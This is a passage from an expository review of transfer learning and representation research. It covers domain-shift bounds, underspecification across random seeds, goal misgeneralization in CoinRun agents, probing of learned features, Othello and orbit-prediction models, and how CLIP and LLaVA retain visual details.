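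ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ [d(Y_S, Y_T) − d(Z_S, Z_T)]²

The bound applies when the bracket isn't negative. Y stands for the labels, Z for the representations, and d is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The bound is loose. For the shirts, it guarantees a combined error of at least about 7 points. In the counterexample with intervals, where the label proportions match, the combined error is 100 percent, but the bound guarantees nothing.

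Zhao and colleagues also trained domain-adversarial networks on three collections of digits with different label proportions. In four pairings of source and target, target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually fell, while source accuracy kept rising. The theory predicts this pattern, but the collections also differ in style, so the label proportions may not be the only cause.

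*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes *testable learning with distribution shift*, in which a learner gets labelled source data and unlabelled target data and must either return an accurate model or reject the target. A learner with both features could reject the customers' photographs because half of them show combinations that never occurred in the source, but a learner with only the feature for whether the shirt is worn would have no reason to reject them.

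### Models with equal test scores

Few real datasets contain two features that agree perfectly, but many contain two that almost do. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that do about equally well on held-out source data. The model it returns may then depend on something arbitrary, such as the random seed.

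Underspecification differs from a conflict between source and target. In an example of such a conflict, doctors sometimes mark suspicious skin lesions with ink, perhaps using information that isn't in the photograph. The most accurate model for these photographs has to use the ink, so every well-trained model will fail in the same way when the ink is missing. With underspecification, some equally accurate model would have worked on the target, and repeated training runs should fail to different degrees.

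To test for this, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50s on ImageNet, differing only in random seed. They tested the networks on altered versions of the test pictures and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. They did the same with 30 fine-tuned copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on about 300 million images. The table gives mean accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

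| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The ResNet-50s varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones, and their ImageNet scores didn't reliably predict which would do better. Two ResNet-50s gave different answers to 16 percent of ImageNet pictures and 51 percent of ObjectNet pictures, even though their average accuracy on ObjectNet was nearly the same. Broader pretraining greatly raised accuracy but didn't remove the variation. All the BiT runs started from the same pretrained weights, so separate pretraining runs might have varied more.

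Still, the variation between runs is small compared with the drop in accuracy they all share. Every ResNet-50 did badly on pixelated pictures, so underspecification, as measured by changing the seed, explains only a little of the failure. But D'Amour and colleagues point out that changing the seed explores only some of the models that fit the source data. The others may include a robust model that this kind of training seldom finds.

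Neighbouring genetic variants often occur together, so a model that predicts a trait can use any one variant from a cluster with about the same accuracy. But variants that are interchangeable in one population may not be in another. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models of eye pressure, each using a different choice of variants. All did about equally well on British people, but their accuracy varied much more on people from other backgrounds, and the rank correlation between the models' accuracy in the two groups was only 0.135.

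Variation between seeds also makes it harder to compare methods. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) used simulations to show that this variation increases the evidence needed to conclude that one medical imaging model is better than another.

### CoinRun and the choice between two goals

The same ambiguity can affect what an agent learns to pursue. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only reaching the coin earned a reward. The levels varied, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward.

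When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, the agent still handled the obstacles well but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralization* because the agent's skills carry over to the new setting but its behaviour serves an unintended goal.

Success rates can make the problem hard to see, since an agent that just runs to the right will hit some coins. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13 percent of levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. The small difference may only mean that the standard agent was better at staying alive. When it missed the coin, it kept moving right instead of going back.

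Langosco and colleagues also separately examined the agent's *critic*, which estimates how much reward is still to come, and its *actor*, which chooses the moves. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level, and a visible coin had no discernible effect on them. In levels where the agent could walk through the end wall, the critic gave its highest value just before the wall, but the actor went through it in all 114 cases. The two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin, and training had not distinguished either substitute from the intended goal.

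In another experiment, the agent had to reach a yellow line in a maze. The test mazes contained a red line and a yellow gem, and the agent went to the gem in 89 percent of 102 cases. Colour and shape had predicted the goal equally well in training, so something about the network or its training method favoured colour. The failures in these experiments were consistent across seeds, so an underspecified task doesn't always produce visible variation between runs. If every run has the same bias, they may all learn the same wrong feature.

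A small amount of the right data can remove the ambiguity. When 2 percent of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent did much better when the coin was moved. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that training with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins throughout the level. An agent trained in a maze with cheese always in the top right corner needed more variation. It still relied on the corner when the cheese could be in any of several nearby places, and stopped only when the cheese could appear across quite a large region. In every case, the designers also had to know which two goals to separate.

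### Assumptions that would rescue transfer

One reply is that these theorems describe worst cases. The proofs use a target picked to make the given learner fail, whereas real targets come from people whose interests overlap with those of the people who produced the source data. Ben-David and colleagues make this point in their paper on the bound. They expect the correct labelling to change little between domains, because people mostly agree on what counts as spam, and whether a word is a noun depends on general properties of the language. The long record of successful transfer supports this expectation.

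But assuming that some rule works in both domains doesn't settle the shirt example, because that is true for both customers. The engineer needs a reason to prefer one rule. One option is to collect a second source that includes people in open shirts, labelled for the intended task, and assume that a rule that holds in every source will also hold in the target. If the labels in the second source depend on whether the shirt is fastened, the rule "worn" fails there and the engineer can reject it. Methods that look for invariant or causal relationships rely on some version of this second assumption.

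Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026), in *Rural Readiness*, review other assumptions that researchers have used:

- The target is a mixture of the sources.
- Source and target differ by a known transformation, such as a rotation.
- Some measure of distance between them is small.
- The domains are random draws from one larger population of domains.
- All tasks share a small set of features.

Most of these assumptions don't help with the original button problem. Even if a network learned to name objects from a hundred sources, from different countries and cameras, the right rule for naming a button would hold in all of them without depending on fastening. The last assumption might help if the source tasks are diverse enough to require every shared feature, including one for fastening. Otherwise the feature has to come from target labels, or from someone who knows that fastening will matter.

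Dwork and colleagues also ask what a learner can achieve without any such assumption. Their motivating example is a diagnostic tool that is trained on data from large hospitals and then used for rural patients. The learner can reject any model that does badly at one of the hospitals, but the data provide no reason to prefer one remaining model over another for an unseen population. They therefore require only that the learner do about as well on the target as the worst remaining model would. This guarantee is strong if the hospitals are varied enough that every bad model does badly at one of them, but it may be almost useless if they all have the same kind of patients.

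The amount of data needed for even this modest guarantee grows in proportion to the number of hospitals. If the learner may instead compete with models that fail at up to 1 percent of the hospitals, the amount needed no longer depends on the number of hospitals. Dwork and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, labelled target examples don't reduce the amount of source data needed until there are enough of them to learn from alone. The shirt example, where one target label was enough, is consistent with this result because the source data had already eliminated all but two rules.

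### When some sources are better than others

Other recent theory grants that source and target share a good rule and asks whether the data can show how best to use the source. Hanneke, Kpotufe and Mahdaviyeh (2023), in *Limits of Model Selection under Transfer Learning*, measure how useful a source is with a *transfer exponent* ρ. When the same model is best in both domains, it satisfies

excess target error ≤ C × (excess source error)^(1/ρ)

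where excess error is the error above that of the best model in the class, and C is a constant. If C is 1 and a model's excess source error is 0.0001, its excess target error can be at most 0.0001 when ρ is 1, but it can be as high as 0.1 when ρ is 4.

The exponent ρ depends on the class of models as well as on the data, so a narrow network and a wide one can have different exponents for the same source and target. Hanneke and colleagues construct cases with two model classes, where the learner has no information about which class has the smaller exponent. With that information, its error could shrink roughly like n^(−1/ρ) for the smaller ρ, where n is the number of source examples. They prove that no method that uses only the samples can guarantee better than the rate for the larger ρ, at least when target labels are few. With a million source examples and exponents of 1 and 4, the two rates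 are about 0.000001 and 0.03, ignoring constants.

Source samples can't show which features matter because the candidate models differ on inputs that are extremely rare in the source. Most source samples contain none of these inputs, which matter much more in the target. Hanneke and colleagues leave open whether further assumptions about the models would narrow the gap.

When there are many sources, a learner has to find the informative ones. Hanneke and Xu (2026), in *When More Data Doesn't Help*, study a case in which all tasks have the same best classifier but some have much noisier labels. Combining only the good sources would work well if they could be identified. Earlier work had shown that this isn't always possible from the data alone when each task has few examples, and Hanneke and Xu prove that this remains true however many examples each task has. Their result requires the number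 of tasks to grow exponentially with the number of examples per task, so it doesn't apply to someone with a dozen large datasets. Hanneke and Xu recommend using outside knowledge, such as which sources are most relevant to the target.

The limit of source data is easiest to see when the target can change while the sources stay the same. *Instrumental Transfer Learning for Solution Operators* (2026) constructs such a case for a kind of regression on functions. Only target observations carry information about the change, so the best guaranteed error can't shrink faster than 1/n₀, where n₀ is the number of target observations, no matter how much source data there is.

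## Whether ignored features are erased: experiments where the answer is known

It's hard to tell from natural photographs whether training erased a feature, because nobody knows exactly what the source task required. Several groups have therefore built datasets where they know which distinctions affect the source label. Their results depend partly on what counts as a feature being present.

### Three senses of "present"

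- A feature is *recoverable in principle* if some function of the representation gives the right answer for every input. Otherwise it is missing in the strict sense.
- It is *linearly recoverable* if a weighted sum of the representation is enough.
- It is *learnable from few examples* if a readout can find it with the number of labels that someone actually has.

Suppose a representation contains two numbers, a and b, each either +1 or −1, and a shirt is fastened exactly when they are equal. The feature is recoverable in principle, because the product ab is +1 when the shirt is fastened and −1 when it isn't. But a linear readout of a and b gets at most three of the four combinations right. If the network also computes ab, the feature becomes linearly recoverable, though finding it may still take more labels than the shirt factory has if ab varies very little compared with a thousand other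 numbers.

Even raw pixels meet the first requirement for every visible distinction, so most disagreements about transfer concern the other two senses.

### How probes mislead

A high probe score does not always mean that the network learned the feature well. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) lists three reasons from earlier research: a flexible probe can learn the task itself, probes often score high even on networks with random weights, and a network may not use the information that a probe recovers. The target may also be easy to predict from some simple part of the input.

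Garg proposes comparing the probe's score R² with two reference points. The floor is the best score possible from a chosen set of simple inputs, and the ceiling is the best score possible from the whole input. No representation can exceed the ceiling, because it contains no information that its input lacks. The quantity of interest is the share of the gap that the probe recovers:

U = (R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

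In one experiment, transformers combined the results of several simulated studies, which requires inferring how much the true effect varies between studies. Garg probed the largest transformer for the total weight that the studies deserve. On a different kind of data, the probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the data contained less information about that weight, not because the representation was worse. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe recovered 0.78 of the range between floor and ceiling on the original data and 0.82 on the new data.

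A low probe score can also mislead, because the feature may be in another layer or in a form that a linear probe can't read, or the probe may have had too few labeled examples. The result can also depend on how the experimenter labels the feature. In experiments with the board game Othello, probes give different results depending on whether the experimenter labels each piece by its color or by whether it belongs to the player whose turn it is.

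### Alice, Bob and the other half of the picture

In *An empirical study of task and feature correlations*, Mohamud and Brink (2025) imagine two engineers. Alice trains a network for her task, then Bob freezes it and fits a new readout for his.

In the simplest model, Alice's label depends only on an input x₁ and Bob's only on x₂. Alice's network computes a single number, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and her training includes weight decay. If the inputs are uncorrelated, x₂ doesn't help Alice, so the best value for w₂ is zero. Bob then receives only x₁ and can do no better than guess. If the inputs are almost perfectly correlated, weight decay favours spreading the weight equally over both, and Bob does well.

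Even a weak correlation can help Bob if the tasks depend on many inputs. Suppose Alice's label depends on the sum of k inputs and Bob's on the sum of k others, and every pair of inputs has correlation α. The two sums then have correlation

αk / (1 − α + αk)

With α = 0.1, this is 0.1 when k is 1 but about 0.92 when k is 100.

The linear model's representation is a single number, which leaves no room for an extra feature and makes erasure look more inevitable than it is. Mohamud and Brink therefore tested larger networks on pictures of two digits side by side. Alice's network takes the whole picture as input but trains only on labels for the left digit, and Bob wants to read the right digit. The right digit matches the left with probability β and is otherwise random. The digits are either handwritten (MNIST) or cropped from photographs of house numbers (SVHN).

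Bob's accuracy rose steadily with β, as expected. But even at β = 0, when the left digit gives no information about the right one, he did better than the 10 percent he would get by guessing. The table gives accuracy in percent for a fully connected network with two hidden layers, after Bob retrained only the output layer.

| Alice's digits | Bob's digits | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | Handwritten | 98.1 | about 49 |
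| Handwritten | House numbers | 98.0 | about 20 |
| House numbers | Handwritten | 79.4 | about 69 |
| House numbers | House numbers | 80.0 | about 19 |

Bob recovers a good deal about handwritten digits and very little about house numbers. The two low results may be no better than guessing. The 10 percent figure assumes that all ten digits are equally common, but nearly a fifth of the digits in the original house-number dataset are 1s. Unless Mohamud and Brink balanced the classes, a readout that always predicted "1" would do about as well.

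Bob did better with a convolutional network when the tasks had little or no correlation. The same filters process both halves of the picture, so the filters Alice trains on left digits also respond to right digits. At β = 0, Alice's convolutional network almost completely ignored the right half, according to a method that estimates each pixel's influence. Bob's new readout still picked up some features from that half.

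For fully connected networks, which don't share weights in this way, Mohamud and Brink point to random initialisation. Alice's network starts with random weights on every pixel, and training leaves some of Bob's information in place. This can't be the whole explanation, because Bob did about as well when all of Alice's weights on the right half started at zero as when they started at random values. The table shows the results for the zero weights. Mohamud and Brink suggest that training disturbs these weights slightly. Each step changes a weight in proportion to the pixel's value and the network's error, and these changes don't cancel exactly over a small batch of pictures. That might also be why Bob read handwritten digits better when Alice's task was harder, since her network kept making errors and its weights kept changing.

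Bob also had tens of thousands of labelled pictures to fit his readout. The experiment shows that the information survives in a linearly recoverable form, but not that he could have found it with forty examples. His accuracy improved further when he also retrained earlier layers.

Mohamud and Brink also tried real photographs. Alice's network learned to tell cats from dogs, and without retraining it separated camels from beds and cattle from beds very well. They suggest this is because dogs, camels and cattle are usually outdoors, while cats and beds are indoors. But camels and cattle also look more like dogs than beds do, so the background may not be the reason. On two tasks with no obvious link to pets, including coffee versus coins, the network did slightly worse than chance until Bob retrained the output layer.

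### Irrelevant properties fade but don't vanish

Comparing a network before and after training shows whether training removed information or failed to add it. Hermann and Lampinen (2020) made this comparison in *What shapes feature representations?*, using pictures in which shape, texture and colour varied independently. They trained networks to classify one of the three properties, then fitted linear probes for all three.

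Even before training, probes on the upper layers performed well above chance. They recovered colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image network. On pictures of a large letter made of small copies of another letter, probes on that layer identified the large letter and the small letter each more than 60 percent of the time, compared with 4.3 percent for guessing.

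Training made the property that the network had to name easier to recover, unless a probe could already recover it perfectly. The other two properties generally became harder to recover than from the untrained network but stayed above chance, so training removed only part of the information about them. In AlexNet, they also became harder to recover from one layer to the next, so a probe on the last layer would understate what the network still contained.

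Training could make a property harder to recover from a network even when that property predicted the label perfectly. When shape and colour always agreed, networks learned to rely on colour, and shape sometimes became less recoverable than before training. When shape and texture always agreed, networks relied on shape. In both cases, they favoured the property that was easier to recover before training. A second property that only partly agreed with the label lost about as much recoverability as one unrelated to the label, unless the agreement was very strong.

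Harder features behaved differently in another experiment, where each input was a list of 32 zeros and ones. An easy feature could be computed as a weighted sum of some entries, while a difficult one depended on whether two other entries differed. The network relied more on the easy feature even when it matched the label 80 percent of the time and the difficult one matched 90 percent. Probes then recovered the difficult feature poorly, and nonlinear probes with 2,048 examples did little better than linear ones.

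A probe could still recover a single input with about 80 percent accuracy, even when the feature it belonged to was useless for predicting the label. If errors on two such inputs are independent, combining them gives the right answer in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 percent of cases. The network had retained imperfect information about the inputs without computing their combination. Probes could not recover the difficult feature from the untrained network either, so training had failed to build it rather than erased it.

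### Learned features can still be faint

In Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, the networks had to output every feature, so each one was needed. In the simplest case, the easy feature was the value of one input and the hard feature was whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks learned both perfectly. Lampinen and colleagues then measured how much of the representation each feature accounted for:

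R²_f = 1 − E‖W f(x) − φ(x)‖² / E‖φ(x)‖²

Here f(x) is the feature's value, φ(x) is the representation with its average subtracted, and W is the linear map that best predicts φ(x) from f(x). A probe usually predicts the feature from the representation instead.

The easy feature accounted for far more of the variation in the representation than the hard one, and its share kept growing long after the network had fully learned it. Reducing the representation to its two main directions of variation preserved the easy feature perfectly but left accuracy on the hard one at chance. Recovering the hard feature required at least four directions.

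Learning order explains part of the gap. Training on the hard feature first narrowed it, but networks still represented the easy feature more strongly. They also represented features that occurred in half of the examples more strongly than equally difficult ones that occurred in a tenth, although they learned both. In pictures of single objects, however, residual networks such as ResNet represented shape more strongly than colour, even though they learned colour first. Some combinations of optimiser and dropout (randomly switching off units during training) also slightly favoured the hard feature.

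These differences affect transfer. Lampinen and colleagues fitted new classifiers to the representations, using a label that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied much more on the easy one, even though the hard one was also linearly recoverable. This is probably because the hard feature was represented more weakly, so it needed larger weights to have the same effect, and weight decay penalizes large weights.

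Most of these networks were small and the tasks artificial. *Representation biases* (2025) points to similar biases in larger models trained on more natural data.

### Random images and frozen ImageNet features

What if the target needs something unlike anything in the source data? Bayle, Mermillod and French (2025), in *Are Current Continual Learning Methods Truly Agnostic?*, tested this with 50,000 small images of random noise. They also drew a random pattern v and labelled each image x by the sign of

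vᵀx

The rule is simple, since one weighted sum of the pixels always gives the right answer. A convolutional network trained on the raw pixels reached 80.6 percent accuracy on new images. Bayle and colleagues then enlarged the images to the usual input size and passed them through a frozen ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. Neither a one-layer nor a two-layer classifier could learn the rule from the ResNet's features. The two-layer classifier's accuracy stayed close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, even on its training images.

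The same frozen network was very useful for ordinary photographs. On CIFAR-10, assigning each photograph to the class whose average features were closest to its own gave 77.2 percent accuracy.

ResNet-18 reduces each image to 512 numbers, but this reduction alone doesn't explain the failure. If those numbers were random weighted sums of the 3,072 original pixel values, they would capture about a sixth of the variation that decides the label, and a linear readout could get about 63 percent of labels right. ResNet-18's actual features evidently preserve less of that variation.

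Bayle and colleagues show that a frozen representation can be almost useless for a rule that is trivial in the pixels. They don't show that ImageNet training removed the information, because they don't report the same test on an untrained ResNet-18, whose random features might have failed as well. Noise images are also an extreme case, much further from what ImageNet contains than a button is.

### Orbits without a law of gravity

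A model that predicts sequences can also succeed at its source task without making a closely related quantity easy to learn. In Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, the source was 10 million simulated solar systems. A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the planets' next positions, and its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned it to output the gravitational force on each planet, which follows Newton's law:

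F ∝ m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. With 1 percent of the forces in our own solar system as labels, the model predicted the rest poorly. A simple nearest-neighbour method that had the true positions, velocities and masses did well with the same share of labels.

They also fine-tuned the model to predict the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. Five samples of systems gave five different formulas, all wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)).

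Part of this test may require information that the orbits don't reveal. A planet's mass is hard to infer from its path around a much heavier star because the mass has almost no effect on that path. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two labelled points from each test system in the fine-tuning data. In the experiment on our solar system, they also rescaled the forces so that the masses cancelled. They trained another model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and it also produced a wrong law.

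The model could predict positions almost perfectly, and the rescaled force depends only on position, so the information about the force had not been erased and was recoverable in principle. But the model lacked a representation from which fine-tuning would produce the right rule.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure to how the data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own random initial representation, so the representations of neighbouring positions started out unrelated. After training, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from these representations with an R² of only about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a blurred cloud.

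Liu and colleagues trained smaller models on continuous coordinates and varied how many past positions the model could see. When the model saw two positions, a linear probe recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999. When it saw a hundred, the R² was about 0.9 for force but about 0.998 for the parameters of the orbit's ellipse. The second model had apparently learned to fit an ellipse and continue it, and it predicted long stretches of orbit more accurately than the first. Its score of 0.9 for force isn't strong evidence that it computed force, because force depends on position, which was part of its input. A floor of the kind Garg proposes would help interpret that score.

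The two models were trained on the same kind of orbits, but different quantities were easy to recover from each. A model can predict an orbit without using the force if another method works well.

### Othello positions with the same legal moves

In Othello, two different boards can allow the same moves. A model that only has to name a legal next move can treat such boards alike, much as an object classifier can treat fastened and unfastened buttons alike.

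Vafa and colleagues trained several types of network on 20 million games, then fine-tuned each one on many small datasets that gave every board a random label. If a network used the whole board to generalise, it should have given different boards unrelated answers. They scored this separation from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect. The transformer scored 0.625 for pairs of boards with different legal moves but only 0.458 for pairs with the same legal moves. All the other types of network showed the same tendency. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a model to draw the board, it often drew a wrong board that had the right legal moves.

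Probing shows that these models largely represent and use the board, even though small amounts of fine-tuning tend to merge boards that allow the same moves. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) recounts that earlier researchers used linear probes to recover the board from a model trained on Othello, and that changing the representation along the probes' directions changed the model's moves. *MetaOthello* (2026) found that linear probes are also accurate on models trained on variants of the game.

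Pretraining also improved accuracy on new tasks that depend on the board. The pretrained transformer was 95.6 percent accurate at identifying which colour had more pieces, compared with 75.4 percent for one that started from random weights. For identifying which half of the board held more black pieces, the figures were 96.5 and 85.5 percent.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, explain why such a model represents squares that don't affect the next move. A transformer can look back at what it computed earlier in a sequence, so training it to reduce errors on later moves can also train it to store information before it is needed, which they call *pre-caching*. A transformer also uses the same weights at every position, so if a square matters at move 30, the computation that tracks it may run at move 10 as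 well. They call this *circuit sharing*.

Rofin and colleagues measured these effects by dividing every training update into parts and estimating how much each part strengthened the representation of a square. The table gives 95 percent confidence intervals on an arbitrary scale.

| Part of the training signal | Squares that affect the legal moves | Squares that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Next move | 2.9 to 12.4 | −4.7 to 2.7 |
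| Pre-caching | −2.0 to 0.7 | 0.6 to 3.1 |
| Circuit sharing | 4.8 to 12.5 | 2.9 to 9.9 |
| Combined | 12.1 to 19.1 | 4.4 to 10.1 |

Squares that don't affect the next move get less total signal, mostly through circuit sharing, and probes recover them less well. When Rofin and colleagues blocked both indirect routes in two simpler tasks, a feature that wasn't yet useful became much harder to recover.

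### When features are erased, weakened or kept

Training is most likely to keep a feature if another output, a later prediction or a shared computation depends on it. For example, almost every Othello square matters at some point in some game. In a network that only names objects, nothing depends on fastening in this way.

Without that support, simple properties that random weights already respond to usually become weaker but remain recoverable. Complete erasure is clearest in the linear model, where the representation could hold only one number. The noise images come close to complete erasure in practice, though training may not be the cause. Features that depend on a particular combination of inputs are more likely to be unrecoverable, mainly because the network may never learn them.

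Detecting whether a shirt is fastened probably requires such a combination. An object classifier may keep some information about edges, cloth and the position of the button without computing whether the button passes through the hole. A linear probe on the last layer could then fail even though a larger readout on an earlier layer, trained on enough labelled shirts, would succeed.

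## Whether image encoders lack details or language models fail to use them

A *vision-language model* is a language model that receives pictures through an attached image encoder. It can often describe a shirt in detail and still get a simple question about the buttons wrong. Either the encoder has no usable feature for fastening, or it has one and the language model, which is the readout here, doesn't use it. Most of the evidence comes from models built on CLIP, and the answer depends heavily on which part of CLIP's output one examines.

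### How CLIP is trained and connected to a language model

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of two networks. One turns a picture into a vector and the other turns a caption into a vector of the same length. They train together on large batches of captioned pictures. If vᵢ is the vector for picture i and tⱼ the vector for caption j, both scaled to length 1, training lowers

−log [exp(vᵢ·tᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(vᵢ·tⱼ/τ)]

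for every picture, along with the equivalent term for every caption. The constant τ sets how sharply the formula separates good matches from bad ones. The loss is low when a picture is more similar to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch. Most of those describe something quite different, so CLIP can usually find the right caption without representing how objects are arranged or what state they are in.

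The image network is usually a transformer that cuts the picture into small squares, or patches. It outputs one vector for each patch, called a *patch token*, and one *summary vector* for the whole picture. A common version divides the picture into a grid of 24 × 24 patches, which gives 576 patch tokens. CLIP's training objective uses only the summary vector.

LLaVA, an open vision-language model from 2023 that many others resemble, discards CLIP's text network and keeps CLIP's image encoder frozen. A small network called the *connector* converts each patch token into a vector the same size as the language model's word vectors. The language model receives these vectors, followed by the question, and writes an answer. Developers train the connector on captioned pictures, then train it together with the language model on conversations about pictures. Because the image encoder stays frozen,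 researchers can compare different readouts of the same features.

### Pairs of pictures that CLIP confuses

Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, argue that the image encoder lacks the details. They searched two large image collections for *CLIP-blind pairs*, which are pairs of pictures whose CLIP vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.95 but whose DINOv2 vectors have a similarity below 0.6. DINOv2 is an encoder trained on pictures without captions. If it separates two pictures that CLIP places close together, CLIP has probably lost a visible difference.

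They turned 150 of the pairs into a test called MMVP. For each pair, they wrote a question about a difference they saw, such as whether a dog is facing left or right. A model answers the question for each picture separately and scores only if both answers are right, so random guessing gets 25 percent. People answered 95.7 percent of the individual questions correctly, which would mean getting about 92 percent of the pairs right if their mistakes were independent. Every model except GPT-4V and Gemini scored below 25 percent, and GPT-4V was more than 50 points behind people. A model can do worse than guessing by giving the same answer for both pictures, because one of those answers must be wrong.

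Newer models do much better. In mid-2026, GPT-5 had the best MMVP result in Wizwand's *vision understanding*, a collection of published scores, at 86.33 percent. That matches 259 of the 300 questions but no whole number of pairs, so it's probably accuracy per question. If so, GPT-5 was about nine points behind people and would score between 73 and 86 percent by pairs. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so current models can probably do better. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-5's design, so we can't tell whether the improvement came from the image encoder or the language model.

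Tong and colleagues also used GPT-4 to sort the questions into nine visual patterns: orientation, the presence of particular features, state, number, position, colour, physical structure, written text and viewpoint. They tested ten CLIP-type models without any language model attached. For each pattern, the models saw 15 pairs of pictures and had to match the two pictures in each pair with two short descriptions. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each of three models matched correctly.

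| Pattern | Original CLIP, 0.4B parameters | DFN, 1.0B | EVA02, 5.0B |
|---|---|---|---|
| State and condition | 20.0 | 73.3 | 66.7 |
| Colour and appearance | 53.3 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Viewpoint | 13.3 | 53.3 | 33.3 |
| Number | 20.0 | 26.7 | 26.7 |
| Position | 13.3 | 26.7 | 26.7 |
| Orientation | 13.3 | 20.0 | 13.3 |
| Average of all nine | 19.3 | 39.3 | 33.3 |

They conclude that larger networks and more data help with only two patterns, state and colour. That conclusion is debatable, since viewpoint also improved a lot in some models and a single pair changes a score by almost seven points. But size clearly isn't enough, because EVA02 has five times as many parameters as DFN and a lower average score. The results are encouraging for buttons, because whether a button is fastened is a state, and state improved more than any other pattern in the table.

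Tong and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 and another CLIP-based model tended to do badly on the same patterns as CLIP, with correlations above 0.7 across the nine. This fits the idea that the language model lacks details because the encoder missed them, but nine patterns is a small sample, and some may be harder for any model.

The search for pairs leaves a larger gap in the argument. A cosine similarity of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees, so the two vectors are close but not identical, and a readout might still separate them. The search also compared only summary vectors, whereas LLaVA's language model receives the patch tokens.

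### The same encoder with another readout

Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, tested whether the detail is present in the patch tokens. They compared CLIP with LLaVA-1.5-7B, which uses the same encoder with the same frozen weights. The main test was What'sUp, a set of photographs that show the same two objects in different arrangements, such as a mug to the left or right of a plate. CLIP chooses the caption whose vector is most similar to the picture's. For LLaVA, the researchers asked whether the picture shows what the caption describes and used the probability of "yes". As in MMVP, a model has to get both pictures of a pair right. The table gives pair accuracy in percent.

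| Relation | CLIP | LLaVA-1.5 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right, first set | 1.9 | 93.2 | 25 |
| Left or right, second set | 10.8 | 97.1 | 25 |
| On or under | 23.3 | 52.4 | 25 |
| In front or behind | 7.8 | 52.9 | 25 |

In the first set, CLIP got 49.0 percent of individual pictures right but almost no pairs, so it must nearly always have chosen the same caption for both pictures. LLaVA could tell the pictures apart, so the frozen encoder's output must contain the information needed to do so. On MMVP questions, which Li and colleagues converted into captions, CLIP got 14.0 percent of pairs right and LLaVA got 36.0 percent, an improvement that still left most pairs unsolved.

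LLaVA differs from CLIP in several ways, and these differences were tested separately. Fine-tuning CLIP on LLaVA's training data, with its image encoder frozen, left its score at 1.9 percent. Adding wrong captions in which "left" and "right" were swapped lowered the score to 1.0 percent. A stronger text encoder didn't raise the score above chance.

To locate the information, the researchers trained two versions of LLaVA, adjusting only a small number of added weights in each. In one, the language model received CLIP's patch tokens, as it usually does, and in the other it received only CLIP's summary vector. The version with patch tokens got 68.9 percent of left-right pairs right. The version with the summary vector got 8.7 percent, which is below guessing, and it was also below guessing on the other three sets. With this training, the language model could therefore recover left and right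 from the patch tokens but not from the summary vector.

So Tong and colleagues may well be right about the representation they measured but wrong about why LLaVA fails. The feature is missing in practice for someone who uses CLIP to search a photo collection, because that search relies on summary vectors, but it is available to someone who attaches a language model to the patch tokens.

But patch tokens alone don't make the relation easy to read. When Li and colleagues trained CLIP to use them, pair accuracy rose only to 9.7 percent. Adding information about each patch's position raised it to 22.3 percent, still slightly below guessing. They also turned LLaVA into a CLIP-like model that produces one vector per picture and compares it with caption vectors. This model scored 95.1 percent when it received the question with the picture and 0 percent when it didn't. Having the question lets the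 model emphasise the relevant detail in the vector, which otherwise has to be useful for every possible question.

The language model may also do some of the visual processing itself. Each patch token has a position in the sequence, so a network that can find the mug and the plate can compare their positions, even if no feature in the encoder represents "left of". Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, found more direct evidence in a task about parts of animals and people, such as a cat's ear. They stopped the patches showing a part from exchanging information with the rest of the picture, first in CLIP, then in the language model, then in both.

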